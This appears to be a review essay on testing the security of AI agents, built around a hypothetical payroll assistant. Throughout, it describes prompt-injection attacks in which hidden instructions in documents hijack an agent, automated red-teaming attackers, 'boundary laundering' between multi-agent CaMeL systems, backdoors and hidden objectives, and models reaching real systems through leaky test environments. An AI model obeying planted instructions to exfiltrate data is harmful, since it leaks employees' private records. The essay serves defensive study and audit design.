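The threat to a real product may be smaller, because Kurakin and colleagues switched off the defences that Google places around its Gemini models, and most of the actions they tried to trigger were harmless, which made the attacks harder for a model to recognise. In a separate test on AgentDojo with those defences on, a version of their attacker driven by GLM-5.3 succeeded against Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 of 80 scenarios, using up to 25 attempts. Prompt Siren, an existing public tool, succeeded in 2. The attacker, goals and number of attempts all differed from those in the main experiment, so the lower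 success rate doesn't show how much the defences helped.

Agents can also design the algorithms that generate attacks. In *Claudini* (2026), agents started with more than 30 published algorithms, wrote new versions, tested them and built on the results. The best new algorithm succeeded in all its tests against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist prompt injection, compared with 82% for the best earlier automated method. Most of the progress came from combining and tuning existing ideas. *Claudini* proposes this kind of automated research as the minimum test for any new defence. This is reasonable, but only where testers have access to the target model's weights, which the algorithm needs.

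### What an automated search still needs

An automated search needs someone to choose the goal. *AutoPI* (2026), for instance, pairs one user task with one attacker goal at a time, then tries attacks until one succeeds or, if the tester prefers, until it reaches a set number of attempts. A search for attacks that make the payroll assistant email a record might never reveal that the assistant also copies records into calendar entries. Wallace and colleagues similarly say that people may find scenarios or kinds of attack that GPT-Red did not explore.

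The search also needs reliable scoring, because a program that tries thousands of attacks and keeps the highest-scoring ones will keep any that exploit a flaw in the scoring. OpenAI's checks therefore reject attacks that alter parts of the conversation a real attacker couldn't reach. *Defenses & Enablers For Skill Injection Attacks on Terminal Based Agents* (2026) uses fixed rules to judge attacks that a cheap open-weight model devised against a more capable commercial one.

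A test result also means little without the number of attempts the attacker was allowed. Testers could report how each attacker's success rate grows with more attempts.

A failed search is weak evidence of security unless the same search succeeds on systems known to be vulnerable, and the table above shows that even this may not be enough. Gemini 3.6 Flash won 91 scenarios against Kimi K3, so it can find weaknesses in a vulnerable model. It won none against Argon, although a stronger attacker could win some. Testers who plant weaknesses to check a search therefore need to make them about as hard to find as the ones they are worried about.

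Developers can also train a model to resist a particular automated attacker, which creates the same problem as a fixed suite. GPT-Red's average success rate against GPT-5.6 was below 4%, but OpenAI had trained GPT-5.6 on attacks from GPT-Red. On difficult attacks and types of task excluded from that training, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of the time, depending on the test. An independent attacker would provide better evidence, but Kurakin and colleagues found that most researchers withhold their adaptive attackers for fear of misuse, and that Prompt Siren was the only public one they could rerun. A standard that required adaptive testing would have to give approved laboratories access to strong attackers and replace those attackers as better models appeared.

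### Two systems that both score zero

Suppose two versions of the payroll assistant both score zero on the 520 documents. The developers of version A trained its model on those documents until it ignored every hidden instruction in them. Version B's model had no such training, but the surrounding software withdraws the email tool whenever the assistant reads a supplier's document. The upper bound calculated from the test results is the same for both versions.

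Running the suite again wouldn't distinguish the two versions. New documents from the same templates might not either, because A's model may have learned to recognise the templates. An adaptive search would probably find an attack that works on A. If it found none, the tester still wouldn't know whether A was secure or the search was too weak.

A simpler test replaces the model with a short program that does what a successful attacker would want. As soon as the assistant loads a supplier's document, the program issues a command to email a payroll record to an outside address. The software in version A sends the email, while the software in version B refuses. The test takes a few minutes and doesn't depend on anyone's skill at writing attacks. It shows that only the model's behaviour protects A from this attack, while B has a barrier that still works after an attacker has taken control of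 the model.

Version B could still be insecure. The assistant might save the payroll record in a folder the supplier can open, or the email tool might become available again while the supplier's text is still in the assistant's memory. The tester has to check these routes too, but it is possible to list an assistant's tools and permissions, unlike all the wordings that might hijack its model.

Version A's failure in this test doesn't show how hard its model is to hijack. The company may still need A, because B can't read a supplier's invoice and then email a reply. To decide whether A is secure enough for that job, the company would need an adaptive attacker that has already found weaknesses of similar difficulty to search A for as long as the attack the company fears would last.

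## From test results to a verdict on the whole system

Looking for hidden instructions that work tests only one way to get salaries out of the payroll assistant. Suppose an employee in sales asks the assistant for the salary file, and the model declines. A tester who reads the answer records a pass. But the search software had already found the file and added it to the model's input, and it would do the same for anyone in the company. A colleague could get the file by rewording the question or querying the search index directly.

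The tester treated one part of the system as if it were enough to assess the whole, which *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls an abstraction error. The model's refusal only showed how the model behaved once.

### What the tests cover

Expressing the coverage of a set of tests as a number requires a list of all the relevant attacks, components and conditions. *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) lists 19 attacker goals, 40 techniques and 112 subtechniques. It omits the exact instructions and tools that attackers use, including the wording of prompt injections, because these are too numerous and change too quickly. A suite with one example of each subtechnique would therefore cover the whole catalogue but test almost none of the ways a prompt injection can be worded.

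The number of cases to test multiplies when each subtechnique is combined with the system's components and conditions. Suppose text can reach the assistant by five routes (chat, supplier documents, incoming email, the staff wiki and the output of tools), and employees have four levels of access. With 112 subtechniques, there are 112 × 5 × 4 = 2,240 combinations. If the company's 520 test documents all use one subtechnique, arrive by one route and run with one level of access, they cover only one combination. Many of the others make no sense, such as poisoning training data through a chat window, but many are plausible.

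A percentage also gives every gap the same weight, although one untested route to the payroll database matters more than ten untested routes to the product manuals. The OWASP AI Exchange guide therefore recommends agreeing on minimum coverage before testing starts, including which layers to test, how deeply and with how many attacks. It also tells testers to report every untested area as a finding, so that the company doesn't treat the staff wiki as secure just because nobody tried to plant anything in it.

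### What the model says and what the system permits

An advisory in the trade publication SC Media argues that an organisation can show that a model behaves safely without showing that the system is secure. It attributes this partly to how testers write their reports. A report sorted by type of attack might list passes for prompt injection, tool access and output filtering, but an auditor still couldn't tell whether anyone had checked that the search enforces access rights. The advisory recommends sorting results by the control that each test examined. It gives no data on how common the problem is, but the advice is sensible and takes little effort to follow.

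Testers have to bypass the model to find out what the system permits. The OWASP guide tells them to send tool requests directly to the software that authorises those requests. A rule that exists only in the system prompt fails this test, because no software enforces it. The guide also tells testers to confirm that each control works in ordinary use before they attack it, because otherwise they can't tell whether the attack broke the control or it never worked.

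These tests can sometimes be exhaustive. If the index holds 2,000 documents and the company has 300 employees, a script can try all 600,000 pairs of employee and document and compare the results with the official list of access rights. If it finds no errors, there were none that day, so the result needs no confidence interval. The check assumes that the official list is right, so it would miss a former payroll manager whom the list still gives access to salaries.

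Testing the model is still necessary. A payroll clerk is allowed to open the salary file, so if a supplier's document hijacks the assistant while she is using it, correct document permissions won't stop the assistant from reading the file.

### Ten sub-claims

The claim that the payroll assistant is secure enough combines at least ten smaller claims that need different kinds of evidence. In the table, "main" marks evidence that can provide most of the support for a claim, and "some" marks evidence that adds support. These ratings are rough and would differ for another system.

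| Sub-claim | Automated attack | Automated configuration check | Design proof | Inspection or manual test | What someone must judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The search returns a file only to employees with a right to it | Some | Main | Some | Some | Who needs which files |
| Each task gets only the tools it needs | Some | Main | Some | Some | What a task needs |
| Hidden instructions cannot send payroll data out | Some | Some | Main, if the design allows one | Some | Which attackers to expect |
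| Ordinary software and logins resist intruders | Some | Some | Some | Main | Which flaws to fix first |
| Nobody has planted anything in the supplier's model or software | Some | Some | None | Some | Whether to trust the supplier (main) |
| Outsiders cannot copy access keys or model weights | Some | Main | Some | Some | How well the supplier guards the weights |
| Logs record every action, and the assistant cannot alter them | Some | Main | Some | Some | How long to keep them |
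| Staff can detect and stop an attack in time | Some | None | None | Main | How fast is fast enough |
| Every important change leads to a new test | None | Main | None | Some | Which changes are important |
| The remaining risk is acceptable | None | None | None | None | Everything |

Automated attacks are much better at showing that a claim is false than that it is true, so none of these claims rests mainly on them. But if an assistant relied only on its model's training to resist hidden instructions, attack tests would be nearly all the evidence the company had for that row.

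Configuration checks do better because they compare settings with a list, but they can mislead when the list doesn't match the claim. In the supply-chain row, for example, a script can compare the model file's cryptographic hash with the one the supplier published. A match shows that nobody altered the file on the way, but not that the supplier's training data were clean.

### What a design can guarantee

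Some designs keep untrusted text away from the part of the system that chooses actions. One is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025. It builds on Simon Willison's earlier proposal to divide the work between two language models. Suppose an employee asks the payroll assistant to find a supplier's latest invoice and email the amount due to the accounts department. Based on the descriptions in *CaMeLoT* (2026) and *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026), a CaMeL version of the assistant would work as follows.

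1. A privileged model reads the employee's request and the descriptions of the tools. It writes a short program that finds the invoice, extracts the amount and emails it to accounts.
2. An interpreter, the software that runs the program, fetches the invoice. The privileged model never sees it.
3. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the invoice and returns the amount.
4. The interpreter stores the amount with labels that record where it came from and who may read it.
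5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against the company's security policies. It then makes the call or blocks it.

Now suppose the invoice contains a hidden instruction to email the payroll records to the supplier. The quarantined model may follow it, but it can only return the wrong text in place of the amount. The program has no step that opens the payroll database, and nothing in the invoice can add one. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this property control-flow integrity, which means that the system's actions stay within a plan that depends only on the user's request and other trusted information. Untrusted data can affect which branch the program takes, but only among those already in the plan.

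No attack test can give this guarantee. The company ran 520 tests in which no attack succeeded, which puts an upper bound of 0.57% on the success rate of similar documents. The design argument covers every wording, including those nobody has thought of yet.

A fixed plan doesn't stop every attack, though. If the program takes the recipient's address from the invoice, the supplier can choose where the email goes. The labels address this case by letting a policy forbid sending private data to anyone without a right to read it. They probably wouldn't stop a false amount on the invoice.

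The guarantee also depends on several assumptions. The employee's request must be trustworthy, which it no longer is if she pastes a supplier's email into it. The tool descriptions and labels must be accurate, the interpreter must be free of serious bugs, and the policies must forbid the right things. As with the verified compiler CompCert, an attacker would do better to look for a false assumption than for an error in the proof.

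According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stops nearly all the injection attacks in the AgentDojo benchmark and completes about as many tasks as other agents. It should work less well when the next step depends on what a document says, as when an employee asks the assistant to do whatever a supplier's email requests. Such guarantees also remain uncommon. The experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues listed the formal verification of security properties as work that still needs doing, and ranked it ninth among the most important priorities for AI security.

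### Secure parts in an insecure system

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested whether a system is secure if every agent in it uses CaMeL. Their system had three agents: an orchestrator that took the user's request, a database agent that looked things up, and a notification agent that could send email and Slack messages. The user asked the system to send a summary of job applicants' details to a colleague on Slack. The researchers had planted an instruction in the database to email the details to an outside address.

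The orchestrator and the database agent followed the same plans as without the attack. But the orchestrator included the summary, which contained the planted instruction, in its request to the notification agent. The notification agent treated that request as coming from its user, so its privileged model read the instruction and wrote a plan with an extra step that emailed the applicants' details to the attacker.

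All three agents had worked as designed. The attack succeeded because text that one agent had classed as untrusted became trusted when it reached another. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. They argue that, under a mild assumption about what users can ask for, any system with two or more such agents and a tool that returns untrusted data lacks control-flow integrity as a whole.

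The researchers had switched off CaMeL's security policies for the experiment. A policy against emailing anyone outside the company might have stopped this attack. Their proposed fix, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and untrusted data between agents through separate channels.

A benchmark alone might not have revealed the problem. On MultiAgentDojo, which Peters-Gill and colleagues built to test multi-agent systems, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. A company that saw only the 0.2% result could reasonably have approved a system with a vulnerability that an attacker can deliberately exploit.

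Conversely, a small test can accompany a strong argument. Peters-Gill and colleagues put CaMeL in each agent and tried an earlier attack in which public data had made a database agent open a private database. The attack failed in all five trials. By the zero-success formula, this only shows that its success rate is probably below 45%. The design gives a much better reason to expect the attack to fail, because untrusted data can't add the step that opens the private database.

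### Writing the argument down

An assurance argument is a written argument that links a security claim to the evidence for it and states its assumptions. Engineers of safety-critical systems have long written such arguments about accidents, under the name safety cases. A good one also lists the doubts that remain. For the third row of the table, the company might write:

- **Claim:** No text in a supplier's document can make the assistant email payroll data to an outsider.
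- **Evidence:** The software withdraws the email tool when the assistant reads a supplier's document. Testers sent email requests directly to the software in that state, and it refused them all.
- **Assumptions:** The software recognises every supplier document. No supplier text is still in the assistant's memory when the email tool comes back.
- **Doubt:** An employee may save an invoice to the staff wiki, where the software would class it as internal.

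If the doubt is justified, the claim is false even though every statement under "evidence" is true. More tests of the email tool wouldn't help. Either the software must track where a document originally came from, or someone must restrict what employees can put on the wiki.

One unsupported step weakens the whole argument. Suppose the company needs all ten sub-claims to be true and is 95% confident in each. If the claims are independent, the chance that all ten are true is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If confidence in one falls to 50%, say because nobody has checked the supplier, the chance for all ten falls to about 32%. Even if the claims are not independent, it can't exceed 50%. The company would gain more from checking the supplier than from running another thousand attack prompts.

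This arithmetic overstates the risk where one defence backs up another. A hidden instruction has to get past both the model's training and the software that switches off the email tool. If the model obeys the hidden instruction in 1% of documents, the software wrongly leaves the tool on in 2% of sessions, and the two failures are unrelated, an attack would succeed 0.02% of the time. But a supplier who learns how to trigger the software fault can do so with every invoice, which raises his success rate to 1%. The argument should therefore state which defences back each other up and why they would not fail together.

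### Fragile assurance and the audit gap

A safety claim may be true and still be fragile. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, call a claim fragile if an independent party can't reproduce the check under comparable conditions, or if the evidence is of the wrong kind to support it.

Seth and Sankarapu also define an audit gap, the difference between the access that a law's accepted evidence assumes and the access that independent verifiers can get. Access ranges from sending queries to examining the weights and training data. They rated 21 laws, guidelines and similar documents, and found that each of their seven main cases had the gap for at least one type of claim. The ratings don't follow the definition closely. California's SB-53 accepts developers' own tests and documents, yet it gets the worst rating because such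 evidence couldn't establish the absence of catastrophic risks. That is a fair criticism of the law, but it concerns the kind of evidence more than the verifiers' access. Seth and Sankarapu checked only four of the 21 documents against the original texts.

Their argument is about models with hidden objectives and doesn't involve an outside attacker. A model that hides an objective during testing produces the same test record as a model without one, so no number of such tests can distinguish them. How far the argument applies to security depends on the sub-claim.

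A model with a planted backdoor may behave normally until somebody uses its secret trigger phrase, and testers who don't know the phrase will probably never type it. A company whose supplier holds the model's weights can't examine them either, so its belief that the model has no backdoor is fragile.

Resistance to hidden instructions is a less severe case. The model isn't concealing anything, and a tester who finds the right wording will see the failure at once, so a longer or better search produces stronger evidence. But a company that claims its system resists adaptive attackers because it passed a fixed test suite is relying on the wrong kind of evidence, which makes the claim fragile.

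The argument hardly applies to document permissions. An independent auditor with access to the index could repeat the check of all 600,000 pairs, and the evidence matches the claim. Seth and Sankarapu agree that behavioural tests are often adequate for narrow, well-specified properties.

They propose adding evidence from inside the model, such as probes that detect a concept in its internal activity. This could help with backdoors if suppliers allow it. For most of the payroll assistant's other risks, the company can more cheaply limit what the assistant can do if an attacker takes control of the model.

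### How much confidence an audit gives

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for independent audits of the leading AI developers. The levels describe how confident the auditor is in the audit's conclusions, so an audit could reach a high level even if it concludes that the developer's security is poor.

| Level | Duration | What the auditor can use | What the audit can still miss | Estimated cost |
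|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of the model, some internal information | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months or longer | Partial access to the model's internals, logs, records of decisions, interviews across departments | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
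| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to models and staff, continuous monitoring | Extremely sophisticated deception; compromised hardware | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware tests, unannounced inspections, several independent teams | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues say the costs are very uncertain. In January 2026 they considered AAL-1 achievable, expected AAL-2 to be achievable by mid-2026, and judged the two highest levels not yet feasible. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

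An AAL-2 audit of the firm that trained the payroll assistant's model would be useful evidence about the supply chain and the protection of the weights, but it would not cover the company's own document permissions or email tool. The company could still borrow the idea of assurance levels and record, for each sub-claim, whether someone relied on a supplier's statement, checked a sample or checked everything.

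### When a verdict expires

Brundage and colleagues want each audit conclusion to list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and the safety settings, and to lapse automatically when an important condition changes. They acknowledge that nobody has agreed on which changes count as important. They also warn auditors against repeating every test after every small update, because that would be unaffordable. The company can keep the cost down by working out which evidence each change affects.

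| Change | Evidence that no longer holds | Evidence that may still hold |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | Attack tests, and measurements of the judge's errors | Document permissions; limits that the surrounding software enforces |
| New tool | Tool permissions, attack tests, any proof that assumed the old list of tools | Storage of access keys |
| New data source | Document permissions, attack tests, rules for labelling untrusted text | Tool permissions |
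| New class of attack | Tests that did not include it, and perhaps the threat model | Guarantees that hold for any input |

Evidence about the software around the model tends to stay valid longer than evidence about the model itself. If the supplier replaces the model, the company has to repeat its attack tests, but the new model still can't use an email tool that the software has withdrawn.

Even removing something counts as a change. The OWASP guide has testers confirm that when someone deletes or restricts a document, it also disappears from the search index and any temporary copies. Otherwise the assistant could keep quoting a salary file that the company thinks it has locked.

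A verdict can also fail because the test was faulty. A commentary in SC Media summarises what several companies disclosed in 2026 about tests of how well AI models can hack. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found three cases in which its models had reached real systems through third-party test environments. OpenAI disclosed a test by the security company Irregular in which a supposedly isolated environment had internet access. The target's invented name happened to match a real domain, and the model broke into the real site. Irregular later said its customers' disclosures came from the same fault in one test scenario.

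A test of the payroll assistant could go wrong the opposite way. If the test environment blocked all outgoing email, every attempt to send out a payroll record would fail, and the assistant would look secure. When the tester discovered the mistake months later, the company would need to know which of its results came from that environment. The commentary recommends that every run leave a dated record of:

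- the version of the test software;
- the network rules in force;
- the list of targets;
- the configuration of the model and its safeguards;
- whether other customers shared the environment;
- where to find the stored evidence.

The commentary also recommends a contract that requires the tester to report any serious fault in an environment used for the customer's tests, even if another customer's test revealed it. Without such records, the company would have to either withdraw all of that tester's results or trust them all.

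### Would standard criteria let a test suite judge the whole system?

Lempinen and colleagues see standard criteria as a precondition for extending AVISE to a system's full security posture. Such criteria would help a great deal, but a test suite can already do more without them than this argument suggests. Even if the criteria existed, a suite still couldn't fully assess a system's security posture.

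The published AVISE test is far from a verdict on the payroll assistant, because it only sends 25 jailbreak attempts to a model and directly supports none of the ten sub-claims. AVISE also needs separate code for each type of system, and sometimes for each component. If a published criterion fixed everything from the system boundary to who decides, developers would know which tests to write and when they had written enough. They could also share the cost, and two suppliers' results would be comparable. The experts in Gekker and colleagues' study ranked protocols for assessing and auditing AI systems seventh in importance, which suggests that they think much of this work lies ahead.

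But the company can start automating before a standard exists. It can check document permissions against its own access list, and tools, keys and software versions against its own inventory. A configuration check is the main evidence for five of the ten sub-claims in the table, and none of those five needs an industry-wide threshold.

A suite built to a standard would check whether a system meets a criterion, not whether the criterion suits the system, so it would also go on reporting a pass after someone discovered a new kind of attack. Suppose a standards body publishes a criterion for assistants that read suppliers' documents and send email. The company's assistant does both, and it can also add entries to a calendar it shares with its suppliers. The suite tests every email route and reports a pass, but a hidden instruction could still make the assistant copy salaries into a calendar entry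 that the supplier can read.

A stricter criterion could fail any system with a tool that isn't on its list. A program could easily enforce that rule, and the rule would have caught the calendar. But it would also fail an assistant for having a calculator, so someone would have to decide which unlisted tools matter. That depends on what each tool can reach and who can see the result, which are facts about this company. A program could gather many of those facts and flag possible gaps, and the company could measure its accuracy on systems with known gaps. But a program can't discover by testing how much risk to employees' salary data is acceptable, because that depends on whose losses the company decides to count.

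## What human evaluators add, and what tools do better

An evaluator has seven tasks: setting the scope and threat model, inventing attacks, running them, judging the results, rating their impact, deciding how much risk to salary data is acceptable, and taking responsibility for that decision. Tools are better than most people at running attacks, and by 2026 they were often better at inventing them too. They are less dependable at judging unusual results, and they can't accept a risk on the company's behalf.

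### Setting the scope

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes how Microsoft's AI red team chooses what to test. The team starts with the harm an attack could do, then works backwards to the ways an attacker could cause it. For the payroll assistant, testers would start with a leaked salary file and list every way it could leave the company, including through the shared calendar. The team also skips attacks that require abilities the model lacks. For example, a small model may be unable to decode instructions written in base64, so testing them would waste time.

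Automated attack tools still need people to supply goals and examples. The attacking agent in *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) plans and refines attacks by itself, but its users must supply the malicious goals and a judge for each one. In *Organization Matters* (2025), an interview study, one practitioner said that experts in each field must write the first examples before a tool can learn to attack systems in that field.

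This evidence describes how people use tools today. It doesn't show that a language model would be bad at choosing goals if asked, and a model that could read the company's permission lists might well suggest the calendar. Microsoft's team also reports its experience without a comparison group.

Human red teaming also tends to be narrower in scope. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) reports that instructions for human teams typically cover systems that are not agents, which people test by typing prompts, while instructions for automated teams cover a wider range of systems. A company that hires people to test the payroll assistant should therefore require them to attack the assistant's tools as well as its conversation.

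### Inventing and running attacks

The largest comparison comes from Crucible, a free platform where people practise attacking AI systems. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 challenges, such as extracting a secret from a system prompt. It treated each user's work on one challenge as a single case.

| Approach | Cases | Share solved |
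|---|---|---|
| Manual only | About 6,280 | 47.6% |
| Automated only | 160 | 76.9% |
| Both | 187 | 63.1% |

In the headline result, cases with any automation had a success rate of 69.5%, compared with 47.6% for the rest. Automated cases had the higher rate on 25 of the 30 challenges, though on some of them only one or two users had automated anything.

The users chose their own methods, and people who can write an attack program probably know more about security, so the difference may partly reflect skill. Mulla and colleagues also identified automated sessions partly by the number of requests, counting any session with more than 1,000 as automated. Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts and manual ones 8, so the comparison shows the benefit of persistence as well as of programs.

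Two of the attacks show what automated tools and human evaluators are each good at. In one challenge, a chatbot had access to a database with a hidden table called "concessions". A program failed 613 times before it put the misspelling "confessions" in a database comment and described the query as safe. The chatbot said the request was not permitted but printed the table anyway. Few people would have made that many attempts. In another challenge, a user extracted a secret in 12 attempts by asking the model to make up a riddle about it and write only the answer.

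Mulla and colleagues recommend that people devise the strategy and programs carry it out. That is plausible, but in their data the users who combined the two did worse than those who only automated. Perhaps people turned to automation after failing by hand, in which case the mixed cases were harder from the start. The speed figures are no help either. The median successful attack took 1.5 minutes by hand and 11.6 with automation, but nobody writes a program for a puzzle they can solve in 90 seconds. (The paper calls this a 5.2-fold difference, although those medians differ by a factor of 7.7.)

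Nasr and colleagues explain why it is hard to compare people and automated tools fairly. An average over human participants mixes experts with beginners, and a tool may make many more attempts than a person in the same time. A buyer would learn more from comparing what each finds for the same money.

More recent results on AI targets favour the tools more clearly. In the competition scenarios where GPT-Red beat the human participants, Wallace and colleagues also tried GPT-5.5, a general-purpose model. It roughly matched the participants' average success rate when it couldn't test its attacks on the target first, and did better when it could. This is a developer's report on its own models, and the average participant is easier to match than the best one. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) cites another benchmark, AIRTBench, on which leading models solved up to 61% of 70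 challenges and were more than 5,000 times as efficient as human operators on the difficult ones.

### Ten professionals on an ordinary network

Part of the payroll assistant's security is conventional. For that part, *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) offers the best comparison. The target was a university network of about 8,000 machines, not an AI system. Ten professionals each had up to ten hours of active work to find vulnerabilities. Lin and colleagues also ran existing AI agents and ARTEMIS, a system of cooperating agents they had built. They scored each finding on severity and technical difficulty. The table shows some of the results.

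| Tester | Findings reported | Share valid | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring professional | 13 | 100% | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS, with several models | 11 | 82% | 95.2 |
| Second professional | 8 | 100% | 90.0 |
| ARTEMIS, with GPT-5 only | 11 | 55% | 53.2 |
| Codex, with GPT-5 | 7 | 57% | 38.6 |
| Lowest-scoring professional | 3 | 100% | 25.4 |

The better version of ARTEMIS beat nine of the ten professionals. GPT-5 did much worse in Codex, an existing coding agent, than in ARTEMIS, so the software around a model makes a large difference to what it finds.

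The version of ARTEMIS that came second cost $59 an hour, so it saved almost nothing compared with a professional at $60. The $18 an hour cited in the paper's abstract was the cost of the version that came seventh.

People and agents missed different flaws. Eight of the ten professionals found a way to take over a Windows machine through a graphical interface. ARTEMIS, which worked badly with graphical interfaces, reported only some minor faults in the same product and moved on. But the professionals gave up on an older server because its encryption was so outdated that browsers refused to connect, while ARTEMIS connected from the command line and broke in. ARTEMIS also failed to notice opportunities for attacks it was able to carry out. When Lin and colleagues picked four flaws it had missed and gave it hints, it found all four.

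The sample was too small for significance tests. The university's IT staff knew about the exercise and allowed actions they would normally have blocked. The top professional had also studied the network before the timed period began. The agents ran on 2025 models, so agents running on current models would probably do better.

### Judging results and rating impact

By the published figures, 69 of the professionals' 71 reports were valid, compared with 15 of 22 from the two versions of ARTEMIS. In one false alarm, ARTEMIS reported that it had logged in with a default password because the server had returned a success code. The server had only sent it back to the login page, which a person looking at the screen would have seen at once.

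Bullwinkel and colleagues find that language models judge simple questions well, such as whether a response contains hate speech. They are less reliable in specialised fields such as medicine and cybersecurity, where Microsoft's team has had to ask experts. Experts are expensive, so it makes sense to design tests with results that anyone can judge, such as whether a fake payroll record has left the company.

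Rating the impact of a finding takes more than recognising the finding. Lin and colleagues gave a critical vulnerability 8 points and an informational one 1 point. A program could apply that scale, but they had to choose it, and the ranking depends on that choice. If they had counted only severity, the winning professional would have come fourth, although ARTEMIS would still have come second.

A leak from the payroll assistant can also harm some people much more than others. Revealing the home address on a payslip may matter little for most employees but endanger one who is hiding from a former partner. A program could apply a rule about such cases, but somebody would first have to think of writing it.

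Accepting the remaining risk and answering for it depend on who has the authority to decide and who can face consequences for a bad decision, not on skills that an experiment can compare.

### What practitioners report

Most security companies now use AI, but few use it for autonomous testing. *How AI is Changing Penetration Testing* (Jones, 2026) reports on research by CREST, a non-profit body that accredits such companies. Of 62 providers in 19 countries, 69% used AI in penetration testing, and 76% (presumably of those already using it) had increased their use in the past year. According to CREST's *AI in Penetration Testing*, 47% of organisations used AI for reporting, 44% for scanning, and only 9%, or five or six firms, for autonomous testing by agents.

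Practitioners told CREST that AI output varied in quality, gave false confidence, and took work to check. One participant at a CREST discussion in February 2026 said, "The AI guard rail is me." Many providers use the time AI saves them to test more thoroughly instead of charging less.

CREST's members sell testing, so they have an interest in saying that testing still needs people. The research also records what providers do and believe, and doesn't measure whether people or tools find more vulnerabilities.

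*AI pentesting in 2026* (2026), a survey of 158 practitioners by the tool vendor Pentest-Tools.com, found that all of them used AI-assisted tools but only 20.3% had a workflow for sorting large numbers of AI-generated findings. It also found that 49.4% tested AI systems only when asked, so a company's usual penetration test may well not cover its AI assistant.

### Should tools only support people?

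Lempinen and colleagues want human evaluators to use automated tests as an aid to their own judgement. The usual argument for this position has four premises:

1. Whether a result matters depends on facts about the organisation that the tools lack.
2. People think of kinds of attack that tools don't.
3. People are better at judging whether an output does harm.
4. Someone must answer for the decision, and a program can't.

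The premise about context depends partly on the limits of present tools, but more on how much information companies give them. A scanner with no information about the company can't tell which files are sensitive, such as those listing salaries. An agent with access to the company's documents could learn most of what an outside tester learns in a week, although giving it that access creates another system to secure. It couldn't look up unrecorded facts, such as a manager's habit of sharing her login with an assistant.

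The claim that people are more inventive depends entirely on current tools, and it has already weakened. GPT-Red learned to plant text that imitates the target model's reasoning, so that the model treats the attacker's instructions as conclusions it has already reached. OpenAI believes this attack was new when GPT-Red found it, though another team discovered it at about the same time.

Automated attackers tend to repeat themselves. In early experiments, Wallace and colleagues trained an attacker against a single defending model, and it often settled on one narrow class of attack, though training against many defenders helped. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) found that successful attacks from an untrained model were slightly more varied than those from the best trained attacker. Adding a reward for variety helped in some training runs and ruined others. *Attacker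 Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) therefore recommends tracking the variety of attacks as well as their success rate. For now, this repetition is a good reason to add human testers, but a company could also get more variety by using several unrelated tools.

The premise about harm combines a claim about recognising harm with a claim about deciding how much is acceptable. Models can get better at recognising harm, such as judging whether instructions for an attack would work, and testers can measure their progress. Deciding how much harm is acceptable means choosing whose losses count. A better model could predict the losses more accurately, but the employees whose salaries are at risk haven't authorised it to make that choice. They may not have authorised the director either, so the company should consult them.

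Accountability doesn't depend on how good the tools are. A program can't lose its job, pay damages or appear before a regulator. Societies could change who answers for automated decisions, but that would take a change in law. This is the most durable premise, but it supports less than people often claim. A person has to make the decision and understand the evidence well enough to defend it, but doesn't have to write the attacks or read every transcript.

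The argument therefore justifies human control over goals, evidence and acceptance, but not human involvement in every task. Where a tool is measurably better, adding a person can make the result worse. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) found that people's poor prompting and gaps in knowledge often held back human-AI teams. Those competitions did not involve attacks on AI systems, but a company reviewing attacks on its AI assistant could have the same problem.

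### How human evaluators go wrong

Human testing costs too much to repeat often. According to Lin and colleagues, a penetration test usually takes one to two weeks. If the company changed the assistant every week and ordered a one-week test each time, it would need a full-time tester for that one system.

Different testers also find different things. The ten professionals in Lin and colleagues' study found 49 distinct vulnerabilities between them, but nobody found more than 13, so a client who hired only one of them would have learned about roughly a quarter of the flaws at most. Most of the flaws were found by only one or two people, though the testers' lists would probably have overlapped more if they had been given more time.

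Feffer and Sinha (2024) surveyed the field in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* and found no settled meaning for the term "red teaming". They warn that presenting it as a remedy for every risk comes close to "security theater". *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) adds that red teams have no standard measure of success. Two teams could both report that they had red-teamed the payroll assistant, although one tried to steal salary data and the other tried to make the chatbot swear.

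People get tired and distracted. One professional in the university study noticed a vulnerable server and never went back to it. ARTEMIS would have assigned an agent to it immediately. It must also be easy, after reading hundreds of refusals, to miss the one transcript in which the model complied. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that red teamers may see a lot of disturbing material, and they want teams to let people step away and to support their mental health.

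Some human evaluators only repeat what their tools report. In Lin and colleagues' study, the weaker professionals relied too heavily on automated scans without checking the results, and missed opportunities because of it. The same habit would be worse with a language model as judge. When the AVISE judge reported 13 successful attacks on Nemotron Nano, only one was real, so an evaluator who accepted that figure without checking it would have passed on 12 false positives.

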